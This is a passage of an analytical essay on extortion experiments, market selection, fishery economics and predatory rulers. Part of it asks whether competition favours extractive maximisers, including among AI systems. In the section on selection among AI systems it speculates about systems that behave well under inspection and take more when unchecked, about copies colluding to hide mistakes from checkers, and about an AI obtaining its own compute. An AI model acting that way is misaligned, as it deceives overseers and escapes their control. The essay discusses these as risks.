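Knowing that the opponent was a program would matter even to students who cared only about money, because a person might change in response to punishment. Suppose you refuse to cooperate with a three-to-one extortioner for ten rounds. You give up about 0.91 points a round, or 9.1 in total. If the extortioner then agrees to cooperate fully, you get 3 points a round instead of 1.91 and recover your losses in nine more rounds. You would never recover them against a fixed program. Students who thought they might be facing a person could therefore have had a selfish reason to hold out. But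 they should have had less reason to do so as the opponent kept ignoring the punishment, and in the long game where students weren't told they were playing a program, they cooperated with extortioners less and less. Resentment or a habit of returning defection explains that better than a plan to make the opponent cooperate.

People are therefore easier to extort when they know they can't change the other side's strategy. Wang and colleagues compare their program to a dominant firm or a state institution with rigid policies, and suggest that companies could build extortionate strategies into AI products.

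### Partners who can be replaced

A person with enough power can also become hard to punish. Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016), in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, had 167 students in Kiel and Hamburg play one another for 60 rounds. In each group, one student was a kind of employer, who played a separate prisoner's dilemma with each of two workers in every round. In 29 of the 46 groups, a third worker waited and earned nothing. After every ten rounds, the employer in these groups could replace one of the active workers with the waiting one. Everyone knew these rules, though not the exact number of rounds.

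When employers could not replace workers, a worker who always defected was guaranteed at least 10 cents a round. A replaced worker got nothing, so employers with the power to replace workers could in theory push their earnings almost to zero. Employers used this power mostly against those who resisted, replacing 51 per cent of workers who cooperated in half of the rounds or fewer and 17 per cent of those who cooperated more.

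Hilbe and his co-authors counted employers as extortioners if they cooperated at least 10 per cent less than their workers and the more cooperative worker earned more than the less cooperative one. Only one of the 17 employers without the power to replace workers met both criteria, compared with 13 of the 29 who had that power. These 13 earned 27.1 cents per game and their workers earned 16.1. When employers had the power but did not extort, both sides averaged 22.1 cents.

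The difference of 5 cents probably overstates what an employer would gain by trying extortion, because the 13 extortioners include only employers whose workers tolerated it. An employer whose workers defected just as often in response would fail the first test and count as a non-extortioner. The 13 also earned less than the 30 cents that both sides would have earned from full cooperation. Still, being able to replace workers did raise employers' earnings. Roles were assigned at random, and employers with this power earned an average of 24.3 cents per game, compared with 20.7 for those without it.

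This supports one of Sebastian's conditions better than the mathematics does. In the mathematics, Ann can extort Bob without having more power than he does. But real people in Bob's position often refuse, and a more powerful extortioner can replace them with people who won't.

### A prize for finishing ahead

Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, gave both players equal power and changed the reward instead. They had 102 students play in pairs without knowing how long the game would last, and analysed 49 rounds. In 15 pairs, there was no prize for beating the other player. In 18 pairs, one randomly chosen student could win €10 by finishing at least 10 per cent ahead, and both students knew which one. In another 18 pairs, either student could win it.

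Without the prize, students cooperated in 55 per cent of rounds and earned 23.1 cents a round. In both versions with the prize, students cooperated in 35 per cent of rounds and earned about 19 cents a round, before any bonus. Ten of the 18 chosen students finished far enough ahead to win.

Many of the winners behaved much like extortioners, and their partners often defected in response. The extortioners didn't give way, and nearly all of those in pairs where only one student could win became less willing to return cooperation towards the end. Without the bonus, extortion would have been a mistake, because the partners' resistance left the extortioners with less from the game itself than the generous players earned in pairs without a bonus.

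At 23.1 cents a round, a student would earn €11.32 over 49 rounds, and the prize for finishing 10 per cent ahead could nearly double that. A smaller prize might not have sustained extortion. Becks and Milinski also acknowledge that the behaviour did not strictly fit Press and Dyson's definition, which requires a fixed relation between the two players' surpluses. But the experiment supports Dyson's view of contests in which relative success counts. People who have to beat a rival may accept a lower score if the rival's score falls further.

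Extortion also made partners less willing to play again. On a scale from 1 (would very much like to play again with this partner) to 7 (not at all), partners gave generous players an average of 2.0, and gave extortioners 5.1 where only one student could win the prize. The ratings had no consequences because the game was over. Where people choose their partners, a reputation like that could leave an extortioner with fewer games.

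### How many people would extort?

Milinski's (2021) review of these experiments, *Extortion*, suggests that about 40 per cent of people might be "potential extortioners disguised as nice folks". That may be a fair summary of how students behaved when the rules rewarded extortion, but it is a poor estimate of how many people have an extortionate character, because the share who extorted depended heavily on the rules. Almost no employers extorted when they lacked the power to replace workers, and Becks and Milinski found no sign of extortion in the pairs without a prize. Even when extortion was rewarded, many students didn't extort, including 16 of the 29 employers who could replace their workers.

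### Test scores and cooperation

None of these experiments compared more and less intelligent players. A selfish player gains nothing by being cleverer in a prisoner's dilemma played once, as the payoff table showed. Cleverness could help in a repeated game, because players have to notice that defecting now will reduce their payoffs later.

In *Are Smarter Groups More Cooperative?* (2008), the economist Garett Jones looked for such an effect in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments that other researchers ran at American universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for every 100-point increase in their university's average score on the SAT, an admissions test. But Jones did not have the players' own scores, and universities with high average scores differ in other ways, such as how wealthy their students are.

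In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos gave people a reasoning test based on abstract patterns, then had higher and lower scorers play the repeated prisoner's dilemma in separate groups. Both kinds of group began with similar levels of cooperation, but as people played more games, cooperation became much more common in the higher-scoring groups.

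Small differences in how reliably people returned cooperation built up into this large gap. Suppose, for illustration, that two players are cooperating and each has a 99 per cent chance of continuing to cooperate in each round. The chance that neither defects in ten rounds is 0.99^20, or about 82 per cent. If each player's chance is 95 per cent instead, the figure falls to about 36 per cent. When players retaliate, a few extra lapses can end cooperation.

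### Kinder aims or better play?

The evidence suggests that more intelligent people cooperated more because they played better, not because they were kinder. Kinder people should have cooperated more even when it didn't benefit them, but when Proto and colleagues ran a version in which each game was likely to end sooner, the higher-scoring groups lost their advantage. Agreeableness, the personality trait closest to kindness, made people more cooperative at first, but the effect faded. The effect of intelligence was strong in games where a quick gain leads to a later loss.

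Playing better can mean cooperating more or cooperating less, though. Against a partner who answers one defection by defecting for ever, cooperating is the better choice only if the chance of another round is high enough, which is at least a half with the usual payoffs. A selfish player who calculates correctly will therefore cooperate in games likely to continue and defect in games likely to end soon.

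A selfish player's best strategy depends as much on the partner as on the length of the game. The player does best by defecting every time against someone who always cooperates, which earns 5 points a round, and by giving in to an extortioner who won't change strategy. More intelligence could therefore make a selfish player more extractive with one partner and more submissive with another. Successful computer strategies show some of this flexibility. In a tournament with 204 strategies, described in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, the highest scorers extorted a number of the weaker entrants but not one another.

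In the experiment by Proto and colleagues, the higher-scoring players were paired with others like themselves, and each could punish the other equally well. Their cooperation gives some reason to hope that capable agents of similar strength will cooperate, but much less reason to hope that a very capable agent would be fair to someone who could neither punish it nor leave.

People also have emotions that other minds may lack. The students in Germany gave up money to hurt an unfair opponent, and an agent without resentment might have accepted the extortioner's terms in the first few rounds. Others may have chosen not to extort because they would have felt guilty. People with high and low scores on a reasoning test probably share most of these feelings, so comparing them provides little evidence about intelligent agents without such feelings. Language models, however, learn from human writing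 and might copy human habits in these games without having the feelings behind them.

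## Does competition leave only maximisers?

Even if most agents have no wish to take all they can, the few that do might grow until they are the only ones left. Markets are the best-studied case of this kind of selection. A firm that keeps losing money has to close, and its customers go to firms that are doing better, whereas a student who does badly against an extortionate program still gets to play the next round. Economists have argued since the 1950s about what kind of firm survives.

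A firm that makes as much profit as it can isn't necessarily an extractive maximiser, since it may earn its money by making things people want. But no amount of profit is enough for it, so the economists' debate helps to test whether competition removes agents that are content with less.

### Surviving without trying

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations. Before long everyone still driving is on that road, and an observer might think they had planned well. Alchian argues that an economist can likewise predict which firms will last without assuming that anyone in them knows how to maximise profit. A firm survives if it makes some profit, whether through judgement or luck.

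Luck can last a long time. In an example Alchian takes from the mathematician Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. So a firm that has lasted a century may have survived through skill or chance, and you can't tell which without knowing how many firms started.

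In 1953, Milton Friedman argued that a business prospers and expands when it happens to act as a profit maximiser would, and otherwise tends to lose resources (Blume and Easley, 2008, *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*). He concluded that economists could treat the surviving businesses as maximisers, whatever their managers were thinking.

Alchian argued that a firm can survive without maximising profit, because it only has to do better than its actual competitors. The fastest runner wins a race "even if all the competitors loaf". By this argument, restrained firms can survive as long as their rivals are also restrained, but one greedier rival may be enough to drive them out. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary economists and defenders of profit maximisation both admire his paper.

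### Paying out too much

Maximising profit can bankrupt a firm whose earnings are uncertain. *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) models a firm with a cash reserve. The firm earns money on average, but its earnings vary randomly, and it fails if the reserve runs out. The owner decides how much of the cash to pay out as dividends. In this model, a profit maximiser is an owner who maximises the expected total of all dividends, with later dividends counting for less.

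This owner pays out nothing while the reserve is small, because failure would end all future dividends. But each extra pound in the reserve adds less protection than the one before, and at some level it is worth less than a pound paid out today. The owner pays out everything above that level. Because the reserve can't grow any further, given unlimited time a long run of losses is certain to use it up, and the firm will fail. If the chance of such a run were 1 per cent a year, the firm would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting one century and a 0.7 per cent chance of lasting five.

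A firm that lets its reserve keep growing has a chance of lasting for ever. If it earns *m* a year on average, pays out a smaller fixed amount *w* and starts with a reserve of *y*, that chance is

1 − e^(−2(*m* − *w*)*y*/*s*)

where *s* is the variance of a year's earnings. Take a firm that earns £10 million in an average year, with a typical variation of £20 million either way, and pays out £5 million. In millions, *s* is 20², or 400. The firm has a 63 per cent chance of lasting for ever if it starts with £40 million in reserve, and an 86 per cent chance if it starts with £80 million. If it pays out £10 million or more, the chance is zero.

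One objection is that an owner who ruins a firm can't be maximising its profit. Dutta and Radner considered defining profit as earnings instead of dividends, but they thought this definition unacceptable because the best policy would then be never to pay investors anything.

A cautious firm also has to attract investors, which it can do if its business is better than most. Suppose it could return £1.50 in present value for every pound invested, while investors get only £1.20 elsewhere. The owner can offer investors £1.20 and use the rest to build the reserve. Investors would insist on profit maximisation only if there were enough equally good firms to absorb all their money. Dutta and Radner conclude that Friedman's argument holds only when others can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit.

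The surviving firms in the model could take a very long time to dominate. If ten profit-maximising firms started every year and lasted 30 years on average, there would be about 300 at any time. If one firm that never failed also started each year, such firms would take 300 years to match the profit maximisers in number and 3,000 years to outnumber them ten to one. No market stays the same for that long. The model refutes the claim that profit maximisers must win, but it gives no reason to expect them to disappear soon.

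The survivors aren't modest either, since they last by accumulating more than a profit maximiser would. An owner who cared only about survival would pay no dividends. Dutta and Radner acknowledge that a large reserve might attract a takeover, which their model leaves out.

### Growing faster

Profit maximisers do better than other firms in a world without random losses. In the main model of *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002), each firm has one owner and can grow only by reinvesting its own revenue. If two owners are equally patient and one firm consistently earns a higher return, the other firm's share of the capital shrinks towards zero. Even a small difference in returns has this effect over time. If two firms start with equal capital, and one grows at 5 per cent a year and the other at 4 per cent, the first will have 2.6 times as much capital after a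 century and about 120 times as much after five centuries.

However, a patient owner can outlast a more efficient one. Survival in this model depends on the return multiplied by the owner's discount factor, the value the owner places today on a pound received next year. Suppose a profit maximiser turns each pound into £1.08 and has a discount factor of 0.95, while a less efficient owner turns each pound into £1.06 and has a discount factor of 0.98. The products are about 1.03 and 1.04, so if those returns continued, the less efficient owner would end up with nearly all the capital, because the maximiser would spend more and reinvest less.

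Even when only profit maximisers survive, the economy may not stabilise. As firms grow, they produce more and prices fall, which can make a different kind of firm the most profitable. Blume and Easley give examples in which production cycles forever. Outside investors can also keep a badly run firm in business if they are wrong about its prospects and don't run out of money.

### The bettor who stakes everything

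The choice with the highest expected gain can differ from the one with the best chance of survival. In a repeated bet, for example, a bettor has a 60 per cent chance of doubling her stake each round and otherwise loses it. Each pound she stakes returns £1.20 on average, so she maximises her expected wealth by staking everything in every round. After ten rounds, her expected wealth is 1.2^10, or about 6.2, times what she started with. But she will have nothing left unless she wins all ten rounds, which would give her 1,024 times her original wealth and has a probability of 0.6^10, or about 0.6 per cent.

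A more cautious bettor stakes 20 per cent of her wealth each time. A win multiplies her wealth by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8. With six wins and four losses she has 1.2^6 × 0.8^4, or 1.22 times what she started with, which is growth of about 2 per cent a round. After a hundred rounds with the same proportion of wins, she would have about 7.5 times her original wealth. Other stakes do worse:

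| Share of wealth staked | Growth per round with 60 per cent wins |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1.5 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 2.0 per cent |
| 40 per cent | −0.2 per cent |
| 100 per cent | Ruin after the first loss |

Economists call the policy with the fastest long-run growth the Kelly rule. The cautious bettor who follows it is still a maximiser, but she maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth. Doubling her wealth adds the same amount to the logarithm however much she starts with, and losing everything is infinitely bad.

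Investment markets differ from this bet because investors' own choices affect the odds. Even so, Blume and Easley (2007) report in *Market Competition and Selection* that if one trader's policy gives the fastest expected growth in her share of total wealth, she eventually owns everything. To do this, she usually has to save as well as bet wisely. This kind of competition rewards an agent that is careful with each bet and never decides it has enough.

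A bettor who stopped at £1,000 would still have £1,000, but her share of all wealth would shrink as the other bettor's fortune grew. A shrinking share doesn't always hurt. A gardener can keep growing potatoes next door to a billionaire, unless the billionaire can buy her water supply or change the law that protects her land.

### Who ends up with the money?

Investors can also lose everything through trades they freely make. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, study *complete* markets, where people can trade claims on every possible event. In such markets, whether someone's wealth lasts depends only on how patient they are and how accurate their beliefs are.

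Suppose six summers in ten are wet. Clare knows this, but Dan thinks wet and dry summers are equally likely, and they trade claims on the weather. If they are equally patient and both want to maximise the expected logarithm of what they consume, each wet summer multiplies Clare's wealth relative to Dan's by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each dry summer multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. These multipliers are the same as the cautious bettor's, so Clare's relative wealth grows by about 2 per cent a year.

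Now suppose Clare has a discount factor of 0.95 and Dan has one of 0.98. Her impatience multiplies her relative wealth by a further 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97, each year. That outweighs the gain from her better forecasts, so her relative wealth shrinks by about 1 per cent a year and Dan ends up with nearly everything. This happens because Clare chose to consume more early on, not because either robbed the other.

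Clare and Dan's success in the market depends on their patience and accuracy, not on what they want the money for. If Dan wants yachts and Clare wants to restore a forest, neither goal gives an advantage. Clare does have to be willing to wait, though, because every tree she pays for now leaves her less to invest.

*Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009) finds limits to this result. Markets eliminate poor forecasters if there is an upper limit on people's total resources or on how strongly they dislike proportional risks. Without either limit, survival depends on how forecasting errors compare with attitudes to risk. When markets are incomplete, optimists can push the price of an asset so high that well-informed investors sensibly spend more now and save less. The well-informed investors' share of the wealth can then disappear, even though they were right.

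The traders in these models are also all assumed to be expected-utility maximisers, so the models show which maximisers win, but not whether maximisers beat other kinds of trader. In their 2008 survey, Blume and Easley call this restriction unfortunate, because economists now have many other plausible accounts of how people choose.

### Two firms and one price

In all these cases, either each agent is too small to affect others' plans, or the model leaves out such effects. When a firm has only a few competitors, it can gain by pursuing a goal other than profit, because its rivals respond to that goal.

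Suppose two firms sell the same product and have no costs. The price is 1 minus their total output. If one produces *a* and the other *b*, the first earns *a*(1 − *a* − *b*), which is highest when *a* is (1 − *b*)/2. If both firms maximise profit, each produces 1/3, the price is 1/3, and each earns 1/9.

Now suppose one firm will produce 1/2 whatever happens, and its rival knows this. The rival's best response is to produce 1/4. The price falls to 1/4, so the committed firm earns 1/8 and its rival earns 1/16. The committed firm could earn more by cutting its output to 3/8 after the rival has settled on 1/4, but if the rival expected that, it would produce more. The committed firm's owner could get the same result by paying the manager a bonus of 1/4 for each unit sold, on top of the profit. The manager would then choose to produce 1/2, and the rival would have to take this into account.

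| | Committed firm earns | Profit maximiser earns |
|---|---|---|
| Two profit maximisers | – | 1/9 each |
| One committed firm, and its rival knows | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| One committed firm, and its rival doesn't know | 1/12 | 1/18 |
| Two committed firms | 0 each | – |

The committed firm gains only if its rival knows about the commitment. If the rival doesn't know and produces 1/3 as usual, the committed firm earns less than it would have by maximising profit. It still finishes ahead of its rival, because it loses 1/36 while the rival loses 1/18. Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* calls this behaviour spiteful and argues that it can help a firm outlast profit maximisers if firms have market power. A firm with a thousand competitors has no such opportunity, because its extra output hardly changes the price.

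Firms that commit to producing 1/2 do badly against each other, as extortioners do, because together they drive the price to zero. Suppose firms in a large population meet at random in separate two-firm markets, everyone can recognise a committed rival, and the more profitable type spreads. If committed firms make up a share *x* of the population, they earn (1 − *x*)/8 on average, while profit maximisers earn *x*/16 + (1 − *x*)/9. The two are equal when *x* is 2/11, or about 18 per cent. Committed firms earn more than maximisers below that share and less above it, so the population settles there and both types survive.

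*What to maximize if you must* (2007) shows much more generally that, in almost every game and for almost every way of distorting what a player wants, some amount of distortion benefits the player. As a result, selection for higher payoffs won't remove all such distortions, and the population won't converge on players who maximise their own payoffs. Such players may also fail to take over when others can see a player's preferences only imperfectly.

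This doesn't mean that competition favours restraint. In the two-firm market, the firm that succeeds by committing to a goal other than maximising profit takes business from its rival, although customers benefit because the price drops from 1/3 to 1/4. In other settings, the same kind of commitment can make an agent kinder.

### When a conscience pays

A shop owner is deciding whether to hire a manager. If she hires nobody, she and the candidate get 1 point each. If she hires an honest manager, they get 3 points each. A dishonest manager would steal and get 5 points, while she would get 0. A candidate who maximises his own points would steal, so if she can see that, she won't hire him and he gets 1 point. If she can see that a candidate's conscience would stop him from stealing, she hires him and he gets 3.

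The advantage disappears if thieves can pass as honest. Suppose the owner judges each candidate correctly with probability *a* and hires those who seem honest. An honest candidate then averages 1 + 2*a* and a thief averages 5 − 4*a*, so honest candidates do better only if *a* is above two thirds. A thief would therefore gain a lot by convincingly faking a conscience, and as thieves get better at it, *a* falls.

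Cooperation can also pay when nobody can read anyone's character, as long as cooperators meet one another often enough. Say that cooperating costs *c* and gives the partner *b*. With probability *r* a player meets someone of the same type, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. Cooperators and defectors do equally well out of the random meetings, except for the cost of cooperating. The cooperators' extra benefit comes from meeting their own type, and it averages *rb*. Cooperation therefore pays when

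*r* > *c*/*b*

Suppose cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3. If some encounters match players with their own type and the rest are random, cooperators do better than defectors only when the matched encounters make up more than a third of the total.

A preference can produce the same behaviour. A player might give weight *k* to the payoff she would get if both players acted as she does, and weight 1 − *k* to her payoff given what the other player actually does. Cooperating changes the first by *b* − *c* and the second by −*c*, so the weighted sum changes by *kb* − *c*. She therefore cooperates whenever *k* is more than *c*/*b*, even with a stranger who may not return the favour. If players meet others of their own type often enough for cooperators to benefit on average, selection can favour players with this preference over purely selfish ones.

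A conscience benefits an agent only when others can recognise it and have something to offer, and sorting helps only agents that tend to meet their own kind. An agent favoured by both mechanisms could therefore be scrupulous with its partners and its own type but still take everything from an outsider.

### Selection among AI systems

Developers build many versions of an AI system, run more copies of the ones that sell and retire the others. Traits that help a version sell will therefore tend to spread, even if no developer set out to create them. If a trading system that exploits careless customers earns more than a fair one, a firm might adopt it because its competitors have. This could happen without the system ever reasoning that it should be greedy, and even if the firm's managers disliked the result.

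Competition between AI systems may leave less room for restraint than competition between factories, because software is cheap to copy. Dutta and Radner's cautious firms survive because others can't copy the best firm instantly and without limit. Copying AI systems has limits too, since running the copies takes chips and electricity, and a developer with a better system has a strong reason to keep it secret. That developer can afford to give up some profit while its lead lasts.

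Selection could also work faster. An advantage of one percentage point a year takes a century to produce a 2.6-fold lead. If the same advantage applied every month, it would take a little over eight years.

Faster selection is dangerous only if it favours dangerous traits, and for now people largely decide which systems succeed. Farmers got sheepdogs by breeding only from dogs that left the sheep alone. Customers who abandon systems that cheat them create a similar pressure towards honesty. But they can respond only to what they notice, so a system that behaves well under inspection and takes more when nobody is checking may sell just as well as an honest one. Customers may also accept harm to other people, as when a farmer who wants cheap water prefers a system that drains a neighbour's well.

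Copies of one system could also meet each other very often, which makes *r* high and favours cooperation between them. That cooperation would help if the copies were working for people, but it could harm people if the copies cooperated to hide their mistakes from the people checking them, who would be outsiders to the group.

Comparisons with biological evolution can mislead here. Blume and Easley warn that the analogy is unclear even for markets, where nothing corresponds neatly to species or genes. Evolution can't look ahead, but developers can test a system before making a million copies of it and remove a harmful trait even if it sells well. A developer that does this alone may lose customers, but a rule that also binds its competitors can remove the disadvantage. If exploiting customers brings in an extra £5 million and the expected fine is £8 million, a developer seeking profit has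 a reason not to exploit them.

Fines and lost sales restrain a system only while it depends on people for what it needs to run. A system that could obtain its own chips and electricity could spread without customers.

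## When does taking pay better than tending or trading?

A maximiser that no longer needs customers can still choose between seizing what others have, running down a resource, looking after it, and trading. It may choose differently in different circumstances, even with the same goal. In economists' models, its best choice depends largely on how patient it is, how securely it holds what it has, how many others draw on the same resource, and how much it would spend or lose by using force.

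### One owner and a slow-growing stock

In 1973 the mathematician Colin Clark showed that a rational fishery owner might deliberately fish the stock to extinction. An earlier study had concluded that a private owner would never reduce the stock below the level that gives the largest sustainable catch.

The simplest version of the model, which Lozada (2019) sets out in *Notes on Fisheries Economics*, assumes that fishing costs nothing and that the price of fish never changes. A lake can hold at most *K* tonnes of fish. When it holds *x* tonnes, the stock grows each year by

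*rx*(1 − *x*/*K*)

where *r* is the growth rate when fish are few and food is plentiful. Leaving one more tonne in the lake adds *r*(1 − 2*x*/*K*) tonnes to each year's growth. Selling that tonne and banking the money earns interest at the discount rate *d*. The owner should therefore fish until the two returns are equal, which leaves a stock of

*x* = (*K*/2)(1 − *d*/*r*)

or nothing at all if *d* is greater than *r*.

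Suppose the lake is full, with 100 tonnes of fish, and *r* is 5 per cent. An owner with a discount rate of 2 per cent should keep 30 tonnes, and one with a discount rate of 6 per cent should keep none. The table gives the present value, in tonnes of fish, of selling the surplus at once and then catching each year's growth.

| Stock kept | Yearly catch | Value at 2 per cent | Value at 6 per cent |
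|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.25 | 112.5 | 70.8 |
| 30 | 1.05 | 122.5 | 87.5 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 112.5 | 97.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Both owners are maximisers, and both want only money. One tends the lake for ever and the other empties it.

The discount rate depends on what else the owner could do with the money, as well as on the owner's patience. A perfectly patient owner who can invest at 6 per cent should still empty the lake, because the fish grow more slowly than the investment. Very capable agents might be patient, but they might also find unusually good investments. If an AI could earn 30 per cent a year by building more computers, hardly any forest or fishery would grow fast enough to be worth keeping for its income.

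Insecure ownership has the same effect as impatience. If the owner has a 3 per cent chance each year of losing the lake, next year's fish are worth about 3 per cent less to her. A patient owner with a discount rate of 2 per cent then behaves as if her rate were 5 per cent, and at that rate the best stock is zero.

### When the last fish are expensive to catch

Fishing usually gets more expensive as fish become scarce, and this can save a stock that an impatient owner would otherwise destroy. In one of Lozada's examples, the lake holds up to 100 tonnes, *r* is 10 per cent, the discount rate is 20 per cent, and catching a tonne costs 50 divided by the number of tonnes left. If fishing were free, the owner would empty the lake. With this cost, by Lozada's formula, the owner keeps 59 tonnes if a tonne sells for 1, about 9 tonnes if it sells for 10, and only 1 tonne if it sells for 100.

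Cutting the cost of fishing to a tenth has the same effect on the stock as raising the price tenfold. Better technology can therefore remove the protection that scarcity gives fish, even if the owner's goals stay the same. Economists still disagree about how often real owners would profit from severe depletion, partly because the cost of catching fish that swim in dense schools rises much less as the stock shrinks.

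Even a patient owner can profit from extinction if the stock is already close to collapse. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, proves this for species with a minimum viable population, below which deaths exceed births. Suppose the minimum is 20 tonnes and the lake has 21. Only the surplus tonne contributes to growth, and it grows as in Clark's model, at up to 5 per cent a year with a ceiling of 80 tonnes. At a discount rate of 2 per cent, the owner's ideal surplus is 24 tonnes, but reaching it would take about 70 years. The catches after that are worth about 10 tonnes today, so she earns more by catching and selling all 21 tonnes now.

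Cropper also finds a case where an impatient owner might conserve the fish. If each extra tonne sold in a year brings in less than the one before, emptying a full lake at once is less attractive. A large starting stock can then survive at a discount rate at which a small one would be fished out. All these models value the fish only as income. John Lienhard, of the University of Houston, objects that such arithmetic treats fish like ore in a mine and ignores the damage to other species. An owner who cared about the lake for its own sake would have a reason to keep it at any interest rate.

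### Several fleets on one lake

A sole owner who leaves a fish in the lake can catch it later, but if several countries share the lake, another country may catch it first. Levhari and Mirman (1980), in *The Great Fish War*, modelled two countries that each take account of the other's fishing. Each year both countries fish, and the remaining stock grows before the next season. In one example, the stock is measured as a fraction of its natural maximum and whatever the countries leave grows to its square root, so if they leave 0.25, the next season starts with 0.5. Each country values any given percentage increase in its catch equally, and values a benefit next year at 0.9 times the same benefit this year.

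A single country with these preferences would take 55 per cent of the stock each year and leave 45 per cent, which is the growth exponent, 0.5, multiplied by the discount factor, 0.9. When two countries fish, each takes 55 per cent of what its rival leaves, as if it were the only owner of that remainder. In equilibrium, each takes 35.5 per cent of the whole stock, because that is 55 per cent of the 64.5 per cent its rival leaves. Together they leave 29 per cent.

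*Fish Wars* extends the model to any number of countries and to coalitions of countries. With *n* separate countries, the same reasoning gives a remaining share of 0.45/(*n* − 0.45(*n* − 1)).

| Countries | Share of stock left each year | Total yearly catch in the long run, as a share of the natural maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 per cent | 25 per cent |
| 2 | 29 per cent | 21 per cent |
| 5 | 14 per cent | 12 per cent |
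| 10 | 8 per cent | 7 per cent |

Ten countries fishing the same stock take a larger share of it than one country would, and end up with less than a third as many fish between them, even though none of them is greedier than the single country. Patience helps much less than removing a rival would. Two countries that valued the future as highly as the present would still leave only a third of the stock. A single country would have to raise its discount rate from 11 per cent to 72 per cent to do as much damage as two countries do together.

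Countries that meet every year can also threaten each other, as players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma do. A sequel also called *The Great Fish War* (1982) examines whether the threat of retaliation could enforce cooperation, and Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, gives conditions for efficient outcomes. Suppose two countries agree to take 27.5 per cent each, and to return to competitive fishing for ever if either cheats. A cheat does best by taking about 40 per cent of the stock in the first year. But over time the collapse of the agreement harms it as much as losing 8 per cent of its catch every year, so it should keep its word. The threat works in this example if the discount factor is above about 0.55, and it depends on each country being able to see what the other catches. Some real communities have sustained shared stocks for a long time with their own rules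 and monitoring.

### Bandits who settle down

The economist Mancur Olson applied similar reasoning to people who live by theft. In the 1920s warlords controlled much of China and taxed their subjects heavily. One of them, Feng Yuxiang, used his army to suppress bandits and defeated a large roving band led by White Wolf. Most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits, although he robbed them every year. Olson explains why in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). A *roving bandit* takes everything he finds and moves on, so people have little reason to produce anything he could steal. A *stationary bandit*, who keeps other thieves out and expects to stay, gets more by taking only part of what people produce.

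Suppose a ruler taxes a region that would produce £100 million a year untaxed, and each percentage point of tax reduces that output by £1 million. A tax of 90 per cent raises £9 million, while a tax of 50 per cent raises £25 million, the most any rate can raise. At the 50 per cent rate, the ruler also gains from spending another pound on roads as long as it adds more than £2 to production, because he collects half of the increase.

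Olson's ruler is still an extractive maximiser. He sets the tax rate that raises the most revenue, and Olson points out that the ruler's appetite for revenue has no natural limit, because he can spend it on armies, prestige and conquest as well as on palaces. A ruling group that also earned its living in the region would tax it less, because higher taxes would reduce the group's own earnings too. If the group earned a third of the region's income after tax and kept all the tax revenue, its best rate would be 25 per cent.

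The ruler's restraint disappears if he expects to lose power soon. Imagine a mill worth £100,000 that pays £5,000 a year in tax. Ignoring interest, a ruler who expects to last 30 years would collect £150,000 and should leave the mill alone. A ruler who expects to last ten years would collect only £50,000, so he does better by seizing the mill. Olson writes that a ruler with no reason to consider future output becomes a roving bandit again. Subjects know this, and since no court can hold an absolute ruler to his promises, they invest less even while he behaves well.

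In a 2006 Marginal Revolution blog post, *Are stationary bandits better?*, the economist Tyler Cowen doubts that stationary bandits are much better than roving ones. Stalin and Mao were about as settled as rulers can be, but they weren't simply maximising their revenue. A ruler who wants to remake society may destroy wealth that a greedy one would have protected. So when people depend on a powerful agent, its secure hold on power is good for them only if it wants something they produce.

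Olson compares the stationary bandit to a rancher who waters his cattle and guards them from wolves. The comparison also suggests that this protection offers little security, because the rancher slaughters the cattle when it suits him and would sell the whole herd if he could earn more by building houses on the land.

### Producing or fighting

Feng's subjects could not have beaten his army. When the two sides are closer in strength, each has to decide how to divide its effort between producing and fighting over what both have produced. The economist Jack Hirshleifer complained in 1994 that mainstream economics had neglected this choice, and wrote that grabbing what you want and defending what you have are "economic activity too".

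In a simple model of this waste, two agents each have 100 hours to divide between working and fighting. Every hour of work produces £1, which goes into a common pool. Each agent wins a share of the pool equal to its share of the total hours spent fighting. If neither fought and they split the pool equally, each would get £100. But if one agent spends no time fighting, the other can win everything by fighting for a few minutes. In equilibrium, each spends 50 hours working and 50 fighting, and gets £50.

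Now suppose one agent has weapons so good that an hour of its fighting counts for 100 of the other's. It fights for about 9 hours and gets £91. The weaker agent fights for 91 hours and gets £9. The stronger agent gets ten times as much as its victim, but it would have got £100 if both had worked and kept what they made. Fighting makes even the stronger agent poorer in this example, because the weaker one spends most of its time fighting instead of producing things to steal.

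The result would be different if the prize were land or a mine, which exists whether or not the victim works. Olson similarly argues that hunter-gatherers have little reason to keep slaves, because a captive can't produce enough to make guarding him worthwhile. Keeping slaves becomes more worthwhile with better weapons or when guarding takes fewer resources.

### An efficient jungle

Force may waste very little if everyone knows who would win. *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) describes a society without property rights where everyone knows the order of strength. A stronger agent can take anything from a weaker one without using up any resources, but each agent can consume only a limited amount. An equilibrium is a distribution of goods in which nobody wants anything they are able to take.

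Such an equilibrium always exists, and the simplest way to find one is to let people choose in order of strength. With three people and three houses, the strongest picks a favourite, the next strongest picks from the other two, and the weakest gets what is left. Under standard assumptions this outcome is efficient, meaning that no change could make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. If the weakest person wanted the strongest person's house, giving it to him would make the strongest person worse off.

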